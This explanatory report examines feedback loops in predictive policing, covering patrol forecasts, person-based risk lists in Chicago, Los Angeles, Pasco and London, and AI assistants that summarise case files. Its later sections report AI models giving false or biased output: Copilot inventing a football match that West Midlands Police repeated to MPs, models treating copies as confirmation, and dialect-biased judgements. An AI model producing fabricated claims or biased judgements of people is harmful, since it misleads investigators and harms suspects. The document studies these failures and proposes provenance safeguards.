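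In an invented example, one district has 100 burglaries and residents report 30 percent of them, while another has 80 and residents report 60 percent. The police receive 30 reports from the first district and 48 from the second, so they send more patrols to the second, even though it has fewer burglaries. Better forecasting software won't fix this if those 78 reports are its only data.

It isn't obvious in advance which neighbourhoods lose out. Poorer areas in the United States do not consistently report less crime, according to research that Akpinar and colleagues review. One study found the highest reporting rate, 44 percent, for assaults in which both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other combinations.

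Policing can also affect how often people report crime, an effect the urn model leaves out. Isaac cites a study of large American cities in which a 10 percent increase in officers per head went with a 1.54 percent increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. Another study found that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. More police might therefore lead to more reports, while a loss of trust could cause the software to underestimate crime in an area.

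Researchers are working on ways to deal with missing reports. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) develops a method for fitting aftershock models when some crimes are missing from the data, and demonstrates it on a simulation much like Bogotá's. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. A mismatch could show an auditor where to look, but it doesn't estimate how many crimes are missing.

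*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) added patrols to a simulation based on the Bogotá study. It tested 105 combinations of settings and measured how unevenly the forecasts led to over-policing across districts. On average, the unfairness score rose from 0.7 percent at the start to 21.5 percent at the end. The share of crimes discovered outside the hotspots explained 69 percent of the variation in the results, compared with only about 5 percent for the share discovered inside them. A department worried about a feedback loop might therefore benefit from keeping some patrols away from the predicted areas.

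The size of the increase is less informative, because the simulation assumed that police would discover 80 to 100 percent of crimes in and around hotspots. Los Angeles officers, who mostly drove straight through PredPol's boxes, can't have discovered close to that share.

### Forecasts against ordinary hot-spot policing in Baltimore

If police stop using forecasts, they will still have to decide where to patrol, and they will probably use a map of recent crime. Semsar and colleagues therefore compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot policing in their simulation of Baltimore. They represented hot-spot policing with two maps of crime density, one based on the previous month's records and the other on about a year's.

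They ran eight scenarios 20 times each, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes used (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and whether reports from the public were included. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting any crime there, so two officers had a 75 percent chance between them. In scenarios with public reports, residents reported 40 percent of crimes.

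Over the 300 days, PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. It also produced the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in their average share of police in five scenarios, and the smallest gap in police relative to crime in six. Lum and Isaac could not have found this because they did not compare the algorithm with another way of allocating patrols.

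But the advantage was shrinking. Over time, PredPol's algorithm spread police less evenly across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios, while the one-month map did so in six and the long-history map in three. PredPol's results also usually changed fastest. By the last day, the long-history map was the most accurate method in six scenarios. Semsar and colleagues suggest that the ranking on fairness might also change in a longer simulation, but they did not run one.

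The direction of the bias depended on the crimes in the data. PredPol's algorithm shifted police towards Black neighbourhoods when the data covered aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it covered all crimes. With all crimes, eight of the ten areas that most often received a larger share of police than their share of crime were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

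These findings are a good reason to test a forecast on local data before using it, but they don't show that the forecast would treat Baltimore's residents fairly. The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. If past policing inflated the records for Black neighbourhoods, sending more officers there would improve the algorithm's scores for accuracy and for police relative to crime. The simulation also uses the same reporting rate everywhere, so the problem in Bogotá can't arise in it, and its patrols never prevent a crime.

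### What happened on real patrols

The main field evidence on racial bias comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes drawn up by either the algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and were not told which. Researchers ran the trial to measure crime reduction, and Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later used it to study arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018).

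The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests across the divisions did not change significantly either. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on algorithm days, after adjusting for unequal numbers of days. The algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime, and arrests per crime were about the same or lower.

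The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not cause a large, immediate change in who was arrested. It could not show whether arrests in Los Angeles were already biased, because the comparison would show no difference if the analysts and the algorithm both sent officers to the same over-policed neighbourhoods. Brantingham and colleagues also had no adequate data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

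The trial was even less able to detect a feedback loop. A loop builds up over time, but the maps changed at random from day to day, and the longest trial lasted about eight months. Crimes that officers recorded on algorithm days also entered the history available to both the algorithm and the analysts, so a loop could have affected both kinds of map. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which are among the crimes least likely to produce a loop. Brantingham and colleagues say there may be reason for pessimism if forecasts use arrests or discretionary offences instead.

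Another problem is the small number of arrests in the trial. In the Southwest division, Black people made up 70 percent of those arrested inside the analysts' boxes (71 of 102) and 76 percent of those arrested inside the algorithm's boxes (158 of 208). That difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real one.

Isaac reanalysed the figures by dividing arrests by the number of residents of each race, and reported a significant increase for Black people inside the boxes. This isn't very convincing, because the same people lived in each division on both kinds of day, so dividing by population can't change the percentage increase for any group. He also appears to have run his tests on arrests per 100,000 residents instead of actual counts, which can make a handful of arrests look like many. In the Foothill division, the number of Black people arrested inside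 the boxes rose from two to nine. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since Isaac had co-written the Oakland study and Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol.

A field experiment in Pittsburgh suggests that patrols may discover very few crimes. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes forecasts of serious violent crime, which people are less likely to report only when police are nearby. Officers made about 20,000 hot-spot patrols and only four arrests, according to Akpinar and colleagues. Those arrests would add almost nothing to the next forecast, even if the software counted them.

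Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, comes closest to measuring the feedback loop. She studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where police used PredPol to choose 24 boxes per district to patrol each shift. In November 2019 the department added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes behind its daytime forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers received. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that police were told to patrol with similar boxes that they were never shown.

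Serious property and violent crime fell by about three crimes for every 1,000 boxes delivered to officers. Jabri also found weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose. Racial gaps in arrests widened for serious violent crime because arrests of White people fell, and for traffic incidents apparently because arrests of Black people rose.

The effects on recorded crime suggest that patrols can either lower or raise later forecasts. When patrols deter robberies, fewer are recorded, so the next forecast for that box falls and police may leave too early. When patrols lead to more traffic stops, more incidents enter the data, and a forecast that included traffic offences would send officers back to make more stops. The department that Jabri studied based its forecasts on assaults, robberies, vehicle crimes, reports of gunfire and, later, burglaries, so they were probably more prone to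 the first problem than the second.

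## How police contact became a score on a person

A patrol forecast uses police records of crimes in a place, while a risk list uses police records about a person, mostly arrests, stops and who else was there. Chicago's list, the best studied, identified people at much higher risk of gun violence than average, but it missed nearly all of the city's killings. Commanders mostly just told officers to make contact with the people on it.

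### From an arrest to a score in Chicago

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of Chicago's model, and the police received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work. The first version was designed to predict who would be killed, using only people's links to earlier homicide victims. Suppose police arrest Adam and Ben together, and on another day arrest Ben and Carl. If someone later kills Carl, Ben has a first-degree link to a victim and Adam has a second-degree link, even if Adam never met Carl. The model counted each person's links over five years and gave more weight to recent ones. It estimated that people with many links had a risk thousands of times that of the general public. This was probably an artefact of the formula, so the developers capped the figure at "500+".

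Later versions predicted whether someone would be the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, the last two versions scored people on how often they had been the victim of a shooting or serious assault, their arrests for violence and illegal weapons, their age at the latest arrest, and whether their involvement in crime was rising or falling. The fifth version also used drug arrests and gang affiliation.

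Being the victim of a shooting or an assault predicted future gun violence far better than a weapons arrest did, according to a press analysis reposted by the AI Incident Database. But the department gave identification numbers only to people it arrested, so gunshot victims whom police had never arrested got no score. Someone arrested for speeding could get one. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores.

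The same score could lead to help or to harsher treatment. The Chicago Police Department says that officers in its Custom Notification programme visited people at risk, warned them about the consequences of their involvement in crime and offered to connect them with social services. But people who received a notification could also face harsher charges if police arrested them again. Another programme sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders, and commanders could use the score as one of ten criteria for choosing them.

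### The first 426 people

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) is RAND's evaluation of the 2013 pilot. In March 2013, police headquarters gave district commanders a list of 426 people. The list was supposed to include the 20 highest scorers in each of the 22 districts and anyone at "500+", but headquarters also used its own intelligence to decide who went on it.

Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the list. Saunders and colleagues watched 48 presentations at the department's crime-review meetings, and nobody mentioned the list in 33 of them. In interviews, commanders said they sent officers to the homes of people on the list, told officers to make contact if they noticed someone on it, or did both. The researchers questioned whether this counted as a prevention strategy.

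Because headquarters had left some people with high scores off the list, the researchers could build a comparison group. They weighted it to resemble the 426 people on the list in age, race, arrest history and links to homicide victims. Over the next year, being on the list made no significant difference to a person's chance of being a homicide or shooting victim. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month after the list came out, but the decline had begun earlier. The researchers found similar falls when they reran the test with false start dates as early as October 2012.

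The list did seem to affect arrests. People on it were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, although this figure is based on nine people arrested from the list and five from the comparison group. The police said this was because officers looked through the list for suspects when there was a shooting. The model had been built to find likely homicide victims. Saunders and colleagues suggest that using the list this way may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators, but they counted arrests, not convictions, so they can't show that the nine were guilty.

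### Old scores and dropped charges

Chicago's inspectors reported in January 2020, after the programme had closed, that nobody had updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. During that time, people who stayed out of trouble kept their old scores, and people arrested for the first time had none. A small share of the records also contained obvious errors, such as crimes dated after the person's death.

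All sworn officers could look up the scores, and no supervisor monitored how they used them. Some officers misunderstood what a score meant. One district commander estimated that about 95 percent of people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said they all were. The department's own data listed 16.3 percent as confirmed gang members.

The model also counted arrests that ended in dropped charges or an acquittal. The inspectors recommended distinguishing arrests from convictions, though they took no position on whether an arrest alone helps to predict violence. It may well help, because cases can fail when a witness is afraid to testify. That would be a reason to include arrests in a model used to offer people help, but it doesn't justify harsher charges for someone no court has convicted.

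### Points in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General published both versions of the LASER formula, so anyone could calculate a score by hand.

| Item | Original points | Points from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 for each incident in the past two years |
| Violent crime | 5 for any on record | 5 for each arrest in the past two years |
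| "Quality police contacts" in the past two years | 1 each | 1 each |

The original formula gave 5 points for violence whether someone had one violent crime on record or ten, but it had no limit on points for police contacts. Six contacts therefore counted for more than any history of violence. The 2017 version partly fixed this. Neither version defined a "quality" contact in writing. Staff told the inspectors it meant an officer's interview card describing an incident involving a gun.

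Many areas didn't follow the formula. Of the eight that inspectors visited, five took informal suggestions from officers, and three of those five worked out the points afterwards so that they could enter the person in the database. Two areas didn't use points. Three areas included people whose arrests were all for property crime, although the programme was supposed to reduce gun violence. Across the city, 112 of the 637 people in the database had no points.

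Only 255 people had a detailed breakdown of their points. Among them, 44 percent had at most one arrest for violent crime, and about half had no gun arrests. These figures probably make some people look less violent than they were, because the inspectors calculated the number of arrests by dividing the points by five. Arrests more than two years old might not show up, and anyone scored under the original formula could appear to have at most one. Even so, 34 people had no points for violence, although the programme was meant for the most violent offenders in each area.

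The racial make-up of the active list roughly matched that of people arrested for serious violent crime in the city. This suggests that selection for the list added little to the racial imbalance already in the arrests. The comparison can't show whether the arrests were fair.

The inspectors concluded that PredPol probably had a limited effect on residents, because two thirds of the boxes visited in January 2019 had ten visits or fewer that month. But the data did not link the boxes to what officers did there, so the inspectors couldn't tell whether the forecasts led officers to stop or arrest more people, or which people. Five visits were recorded as lasting more than ten hours, but according to the logs, the officers had spent that time on calls and other work in the surrounding areas.

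### Visits without a crime in Pasco County

Follow-up under the Pasco list had no limit. *Targeted*, McGrory and Bedi's (2020) investigation for the Tampa Bay Times, reported that the sheriff's office gave people points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. Scores rose further for people who appeared in five or more police reports, even as witnesses or victims. Every three months analysts reviewed the highest scorers and chose about 100 "prolific offenders". A separate scheme for young people used school grades and absences, according to the digital rights group EFF.

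Nearly 1,000 people became targets in five years, and at least one in ten was under 18. Deputies made more than 12,500 checks. One former deputy described the instructions as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." Deputies went at least 21 times in about four months to the home of Rio Wojtecki, a 15-year-old whose only charges were for stealing motorized bicycles from carports. Some visits were polite, and two parents told the reporters they were glad of the help.

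Robert Jones's son was a target. Deputies at Jones's house looked through a window and saw his son's 17-year-old friend smoking a cigarette. When Jones wouldn't make the boys come out, the deputies arrested him for contributing to the delinquency of a minor and resisting an officer. They arrested him twice more within about three months, once for missing a hearing about a property code citation that he said he never received. Prosecutors dropped the charges from the first and third arrests. Jones moved his family to another county, and he and three other people sued the sheriff.

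The sheriff's office said the programme reduced burglaries and thefts. But McGrory and Bedi found similar declines in property crime in the seven largest neighbouring police jurisdictions, while violent crime rose only in Pasco.

The case settled just before trial for $105,000. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) includes a statement that the checks interfered with family life and went beyond the "implied license" that lets anyone, including a deputy, knock on a stranger's door. It also records that the sheriff denies liability and that the court had not found the written policies unconstitutional on their face. Wilson (2024), writing in *Case Closed* for the law firm that represented the families, nevertheless presents the settlement as an admission that the programme repeatedly violated the constitution. The judge had left for trial the question of whether deputies violated these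 families' rights, so no court decided it.

### Copies of London's Gangs Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Violence Matrix after the 2011 riots to identify gang members and rank them by the harm they might do. Its main lesson is that it can be hard to remove a person from a list once copies exist. In 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found that local officers kept informal lists that still included people who no longer met the criteria, according to IT Pro's *ICO says Metropolitan Police breached data protection laws with Gangs Matrix*. According to the ICO's *Metropolitan Police Gangs Matrix*, officers had also failed to separate victims of gang crime properly from offenders, although the regulator accepted that the database had a valid purpose.

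A review for London's mayor that year found that young Black men were on the Matrix out of proportion to their likelihood of offending or becoming victims. It also recommended that police make sure the "gang" label did not follow people after their removal. MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2021), an update from the mayor's policing office, reports that police then reviewed everyone in the lowest risk category and removed 488 people because no current information linked them to gangs. That was about one in eight of the people on the Matrix. Police also stopped sending whole lists to other agencies and later let partners view the data without downloading it.

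### How the loop closes

All four lists could create a feedback loop. Contact with police raised a person's score or helped get them on the list, and being on the list encouraged more contact. As in the urn model of patrols, the records partly reflected where officers had been looking.

The link was most direct in Los Angeles. Police guidance said that officers who saw someone on the list could stop them, conduct a field interview and let them go. An interview card that described an incident with a gun could then add a point to the person's score. The standard bulletin warned that being on the list was not grounds for a stop, but one area's bulletins told officers to stop the person anyway. Still, nobody knows how much stopping people on the list raised their scores. Arrests and stops made up nearly half of the updates in the database, but few of them were clearly tied to the programme. Officers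 who went looking for people on the list failed to find them about 70 percent of the time.

In Chicago's pilot, people on the list were about 50 percent more likely than the comparison group to have at least one "contact card", an officer's record of an encounter. Contact cards did not count towards the score, and arrests overall did not rise significantly. But people on the list were arrested more often for shootings, and later versions of the model could have counted those arrests as violent incidents. If being on the list raised a person's later score, it would have had to do so through those arrests.

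Pasco's loop is the easiest to see. Deputies who visited a home could find tall grass, a missing house number or a teenager smoking, and write a report or make an arrest. These were purely discovered incidents, since nobody had called the police about them. Deputies also recorded information about relatives and friends, so a visit to one person could start a file on another.

Labels also outlasted the reasons for them. Dalanea Taylor had been out of prison for nine months without another arrest when Pasco deputies said they would keep checking on her for a "couple of years". In Los Angeles, the database did not record when someone became active or inactive, so inspectors couldn't tell how long people had been on the list. Chicago's inspectors recommended deleting old scores from police databases, but officers had also typed scores into arrest reports. An AI assistant that searches those reports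 could put an old score into a new case summary without mentioning that the inspector general had found the scores unreliable.

### Whether the lists found the violent few

Supporters of risk lists argue that police should concentrate on the few people behind most violence, and Chicago's first model did identify people at higher risk. In the year after the list came out, 6.8 percent of the people on it were shot or arrested for a shooting, compared with about 3 percent of others with a link to a homicide victim and 0.2 percent of people with an arrest record but no such link.

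However, the list was very short compared with the number of people involved in violence. Three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were among the 426 on the list, so its recall and precision for predicting homicide victims were both 0.7 percent. According to figures in Saunders and colleagues, about 2,500 people with arrest records were either victims of shootings or arrested for them. Only 29 of these people were on the list, and more than three quarters of the 2,500 had no link to an earlier homicide victim.

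A longer list would have found more of those 2,500 people but also produced many more false alarms. If police had listed everyone with at least one link, roughly 18,000 people, they would have included about 22 percent of the 2,500. About 97 percent of the people on that list would have been neither shot nor arrested for a shooting during the year.

The developers later reported much better results for a newer version, in which 29 percent of the top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is a real concentration of risk, even allowing for the longer period. But if the figure includes people arrested for shootings, use of the list may have raised it, because officers were using the list to look for suspects.

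The evidence from the other cities is weaker. Homicides in the first Los Angeles area to use LASER fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, according to the department's research partner, which had helped design the programme. Because LASER also sent extra patrols to violent streets, the fall can't be attributed to the list alone. London's review found that offending and victimisation fell among people on the Matrix, and Scotland Yard said the database "saved lives", according to BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. But police tend to add people when their offending is at its worst, so some would probably have offended less anyway.

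The precision a list needs depends on what police do with it. A precision of 29 percent might be excellent if being on the list leads to an offer of a job or counselling, because a mistake then does little harm. But if it leads to deputies visiting at night, the same precision means that most visits go to people who would not have been involved in a shooting.

### Why the programmes ended

Chicago's programme closed on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out. The department had no plan to continue without the money, and in August 2019 it still did not have its own copy of the model.

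Los Angeles police suspended the offender list in August 2018, after public criticism but before the inspectors reported. They worked on a revised version with narrower criteria and a right of appeal, but the police chief, Michel Moore, cancelled the programme in 2019. He told the police commission that the department would not use programmes that failed to produce results, according to Audacy's *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program*.

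Pasco's sheriff told a court in 2023 that his office was phasing out its list, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024). The 2024 settlement added a court-enforceable promise not to bring back a similar programme.

London's police met the data regulator's demands in 2020 and kept using the Matrix. They later decided to scrap it after years of complaints about its effect on young Black people, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police to scrap and replace ‘racist’ Gangs Violence Matrix*. They planned a replacement, which human rights groups expected to have the same problems.

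## How AI-written text can return as evidence

Patrol forecasts and risk lists changed their own data by sending officers to streets and homes, where the officers made new records. An AI assistant can change its data without a police visit, because it both reads and writes documents. If a detective saves its summary of a witness interview to the case file, a later search may return both the interview and the summary, making one account look like two.

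In laboratory tests, some language models treat copies as extra evidence, and an English police force has repeated a chatbot's false claims to local officials and MPs. But no published audit has measured how often AI-written text returns as evidence in a police force.

This loop is easy to confuse with two other problems. An assistant may repeat an old police allegation without the doubts that went with it, or its training may lead it to judge some groups more harshly. Both problems can do harm without feedback, and both can also put bad material into the loop.

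### Old allegations without their doubts

Police files contain many claims that nobody proved, such as the gang labels on risk lists. In an invented example, an officer writes that an anonymous caller thinks Dean may be in a gang, and adds a page later that checks found nothing to support this. When an AI assistant searches the file for Dean's associates, it may retrieve the claim but miss the results of the checks. The assistant then writes that Dean has "reported gang links", and the next person to use the summary leaves out the word "reported".

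Calder and colleagues warn that a model may also reproduce any victim-blaming language from officers' statements. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) adds that generative AI can strengthen a text's sentiment, whether positive or negative, so a slightly hostile incident report could become a plainly hostile summary.

Detectives have always been able to repeat a bad label, but an AI assistant makes an old note much more likely to turn up, because it can search in seconds through documents that nobody would have reread. Repeated searches don't strengthen the label unless someone files the results.

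### One account counted twice

Suppose two people separately tell police that they saw Dean's van outside a warehouse on the night of a burglary. Each account has a likelihood ratio of 5, meaning it is five times as probable if the van was there as if it wasn't. Because the accounts are independent, a detective can multiply the ratios to get 25. If the odds that the van was there were 1 to 10 before the two accounts, they are now 25 to 10, a probability of about 71 percent.

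Now suppose that only one person saw the van, and the other document is an AI summary of that person's interview. The general rule for combining two pieces of evidence is

LR(E₁ and E₂) = LR(E₁) × LR(E₂ given E₁)

The last term measures how much the second document adds for someone who already has the first. The assistant would have produced the same summary of the interview whether or not the witness was right, so this term is 1. The combined ratio stays at 5, and the probability is about 33 percent. If the detective counted the summary as a separate account, the probability would wrongly rise to 71 percent, and counting a further copy the same way would raise it to 93 percent.

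Checking the citations won't reveal the mistake. The assistant reports that two sources place the van at the warehouse and links to both, and the detective finds the van mentioned in each document. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace how AI agents reach their answers, a citation is only an assertion that a source supports a claim. Both assertions are true here, but the detective also needs a link from the summary back to the interview, which a citation to the summary doesn't provide.

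An AI-written summary of an interview could rank above the interview itself in search results, because the summary states the point plainly, much as a detective might type it, while the witness may have reached it only after several minutes on another subject. If the software passes only ten passages to the model, each passage that repeats the same point takes a place that other evidence could have had.

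An invented detail is worse than a copied one because it isn't based on any true account. Calder and colleagues report that when Hertfordshire police tried out software that drafts witness statements, one draft described a woman as having average height and brown hair, though the witness had not described her at all. If the draft had gone into the file uncorrected, a later search for a brown-haired woman could have returned it as a witness's description.

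Many accounts are only partly independent. For example, two officers may each have seen an arrest but talked about it in the car before writing their statements. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much weight such accounts should carry in a simple case where three reports from one source agree and each report is right 65 percent of the time. The likelihood ratios below follow from the paper's figures.

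| Correlation between whether the reports are right | Worth, in independent reports | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Even a modest correlation between reports removes much of the value of the extra ones. Conversely, if an assistant polishes two officers' independent statements until they are nearly identical, a court may mistake them for one account and lose real evidence.

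### Copilot's claims in the West Midlands

The closest documented case concerns a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv in November 2025. On 16 October, Birmingham's safety advisory group advised against letting the Israeli club's fans attend. West Midlands Police then wrote a report so that the group could reconsider the decision on 24 October. The report referred to a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

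*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, gives two accounts of the mistake. The force's chief constable told inspectors that it had not used AI to prepare the report, but another interviewee said the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search. In a later letter to MPs, the chief constable accepted that Copilot was the source and said the force had believed the match came from Google.

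Police did not mention the invented match in their briefing on 16 October, when the group first advised the ban. But Cooke wrote that the errors in the later report would already have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match, in Amsterdam, also came from a Copilot query. Senior officers repeated this inaccurate information to the advisory group and in evidence to the committee.

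People and chatbots both seem to have contributed to the errors. Dutch police told inspectors that one officer had suffered hearing loss, but the report said "several officers" were injured. They also said that a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown a Maccabi fan into a canal, while the report said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river. The officer who spoke to Dutch police had turned his handwritten notes into an email and disposed of the originals, so inspectors could not establish exactly what he had heard. Some of the errors had already appeared in a commander's letter two weeks earlier. One officer said the force based its main media messages on the report.

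Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. An assistant could make such bias worse if a detective asks a leading question, files the answer and bases the next question on it. Calder and colleagues warn that a slanted prompt can skew a model's output, but nobody seems to have tested this with questions detectives ask in real investigations.

The police complaints watchdog, the IOPC (2026), is investigating an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. As of August, it had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

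In the West Midlands case, police briefings included a chatbot's false claims without identifying the chatbot as the source. This is only half of the loop, because there is no report of a later AI search finding those briefings and treating them as confirmation.

### Whether models notice copies

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether models mistake repetition for confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Each model saw either one news report of a claim or three identical reports from different outlets, and had to answer whether the claim was true. In another version, the three reports came with a note that they were all reprints of one story.

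| Model | False claims accepted: one report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Copies had a very large effect on the two smaller models, and adding the note did not significantly change their results. The increases for the Gemini models could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the note perfectly when the reports were identical, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording, and still accepted 36 percent when a note said they were rewrites of one story. This matters for police because an assistant's summary is usually a reworded copy.

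All four models are old by late-2026 standards, and some newer ones do much better. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources about a yes-or-no question, and told them how reliable the reports were, which source each came from and how closely reports from the same source were related. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, counted three copies of a report as about 2.9 independent reports.

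Case files don't give exact figures for how much reports depend on one another. When the researchers withheld those figures and described the dependence in words, Opus gave the precise answer in only 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, although both still took the dependence into account. Nobody tested how the models perform when they have to work out for themselves which reports share a source.

Instructing models to count each source once nearly eliminated Haiku's errors when the reports were pure copies. But it made Opus and Sol less accurate when reports from the same source were independent, because they followed the instruction and ignored good evidence.

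Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repeating a claim could reverse a model's preference for a more credible source, and that prompting did not sufficiently fix this. An AI assistant reading a case file might therefore give more weight to an anonymous tip that appears in five summaries than to a direct witness's account that appears once.

A model may be especially bad at catching its own mistakes when they return as evidence. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested twelve models and found that they accepted wrong answers more readily when these resembled errors they were already likely to make. For example, 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, but a model prone to answering 137 is more easily persuaded by a faulty calculator that returns 137. An assistant that misread an interview might therefore find its own mistaken summary convincing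 when it reads it later.

Asking the model to check a passage first may not help much. On logic problems, models went on to use 93 to 100 percent of the suggested answers that they had correctly rejected in a separate check.

### Bias by dialect and group

Some models produce different judgements of people depending on how they speak or write. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes the best-known experiments, which Hofmann and colleagues published in 2024. Models such as GPT-4 gave positive descriptions of African Americans when the prompt mentioned race, but produced negative judgements when the only clue was that a text was in African American English.

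More recent tests have also found dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026) used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African American English, and measured which stereotyped traits the models associated with each. The bias was worse when a model saw both tweets together. Extra training reduced the bias for some traits when the model judged tweets separately, but it helped less consistently when the model compared them side by side. A detective who asks an assistant to compare two witnesses is asking for the same kind of comparison.

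Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found covert bias in housing judgements that extended beyond American dialects to Nigerian varieties of English. Calder and colleagues also cite research in which AI summaries of care records emphasised different things depending on the person's gender.

Models may also change the meaning of a speaker's words. All six models tested in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) were more likely to continue African American English text in standard English than in the same dialect. In African American English, "Dean be at the garage" means he is often there. If software changes this to "Dean is at the garage", the transcript places him there at the time of the call.

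The dialect experiments used material such as tweets and housing questions, so they don't show how large the effect would be in criminal cases. A model's answers don't change its training, so a model that is harsher on one dialect will be about as harsh in the thousandth case as in the first. This kind of bias is therefore not a feedback loop, but a biased summary can enter one once someone files it, and the model's bias could grow if a company later trained it on those files.

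### How it compares with patrol feedback

The loop in case files can run much faster than the one in patrol forecasts. A forecast changes only after officers find and record more crime, and in Ensign and colleagues' simulations the patrols took many days to drift. An assistant can retrieve a summary as soon as the software indexes it, perhaps the same afternoon, and the company doesn't need to retrain the model. A single extra document can be enough to mislead a detective.

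Repeated passes through a model can add to the effect. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed two small models one observation, then eight reports that relayed it without adding evidence, each quoting the model's own previous estimate. Although the prompts identified the reports as relays, the models' odds shifted by a factor of about three on average.

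In other ways the loop is weaker than in predictive policing. Police routinely draw up new patrol maps, whereas a summary returns only if someone files it and a later search finds it. A detective can also end the loop by going back to the recording. Products such as Longeye keep cases separate, so a mistake may stay in one file, while a bad forecast can affect a whole neighbourhood. Shared intelligence databases are riskier because they don't keep cases separate.

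Courts won't always catch the error. Calder and colleagues note that 73 percent of magistrates' court cases and 61 percent of Crown Court cases in England and Wales end in a guilty plea. The prosecution may then rely on the police case summary at sentencing, with no trial to test it, and mistakes in the summary could later affect risk assessments and parole decisions.

Marking the origin of each passage could help prevent AI-written text from being counted as new evidence. Software can record which passages a model received when it wrote a summary and attach that record to the summary. Later searches could then group an interview with everything derived from it and present them as one account. This should be easier than correcting a patrol forecast, which requires reliable records of where officers spent their time. It would also keep two independent statements separate even if their wording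 was almost the same, which a blanket rule to count each source once might not.

The model still has to use the labels properly. Huang and colleagues trained their models to ignore relays and respond to new evidence, which cut the drift by about 90 percent. When they simulated people who repeated a model's reports more often when it was more confident, training reduced the models' errors by 65 to 91 percent, depending on the model and the measure.

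Police would need to add the labels when the text is written, because copies are hard to find afterwards. In Metales and colleagues' tests, software that looked for similar wording linked 92 percent of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of the 600 versions that AI models had reworded. A method that compared the names in each report was good at spotting AI rewrites, but recognised only 17 percent of real news stories that shared a source.

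A label can also easily be lost when an officer pastes a paragraph into an email or retypes it in a briefing. When West Midlands officers gave evidence to MPs, they repeated Copilot's claims aloud, and only they could have said where the claims came from.

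## How often crime forecasts and gunshot alerts were right

Feedback loops do the most harm when police act on a tool's wrong output. Outsiders have been able to compare crime forecasts and gunshot alerts with what happened. In Plainfield, New Jersey, fewer than one forecast in 200 matched a reported crime. In Chicago, police recorded a gun-related crime after about one gunshot alert in ten.

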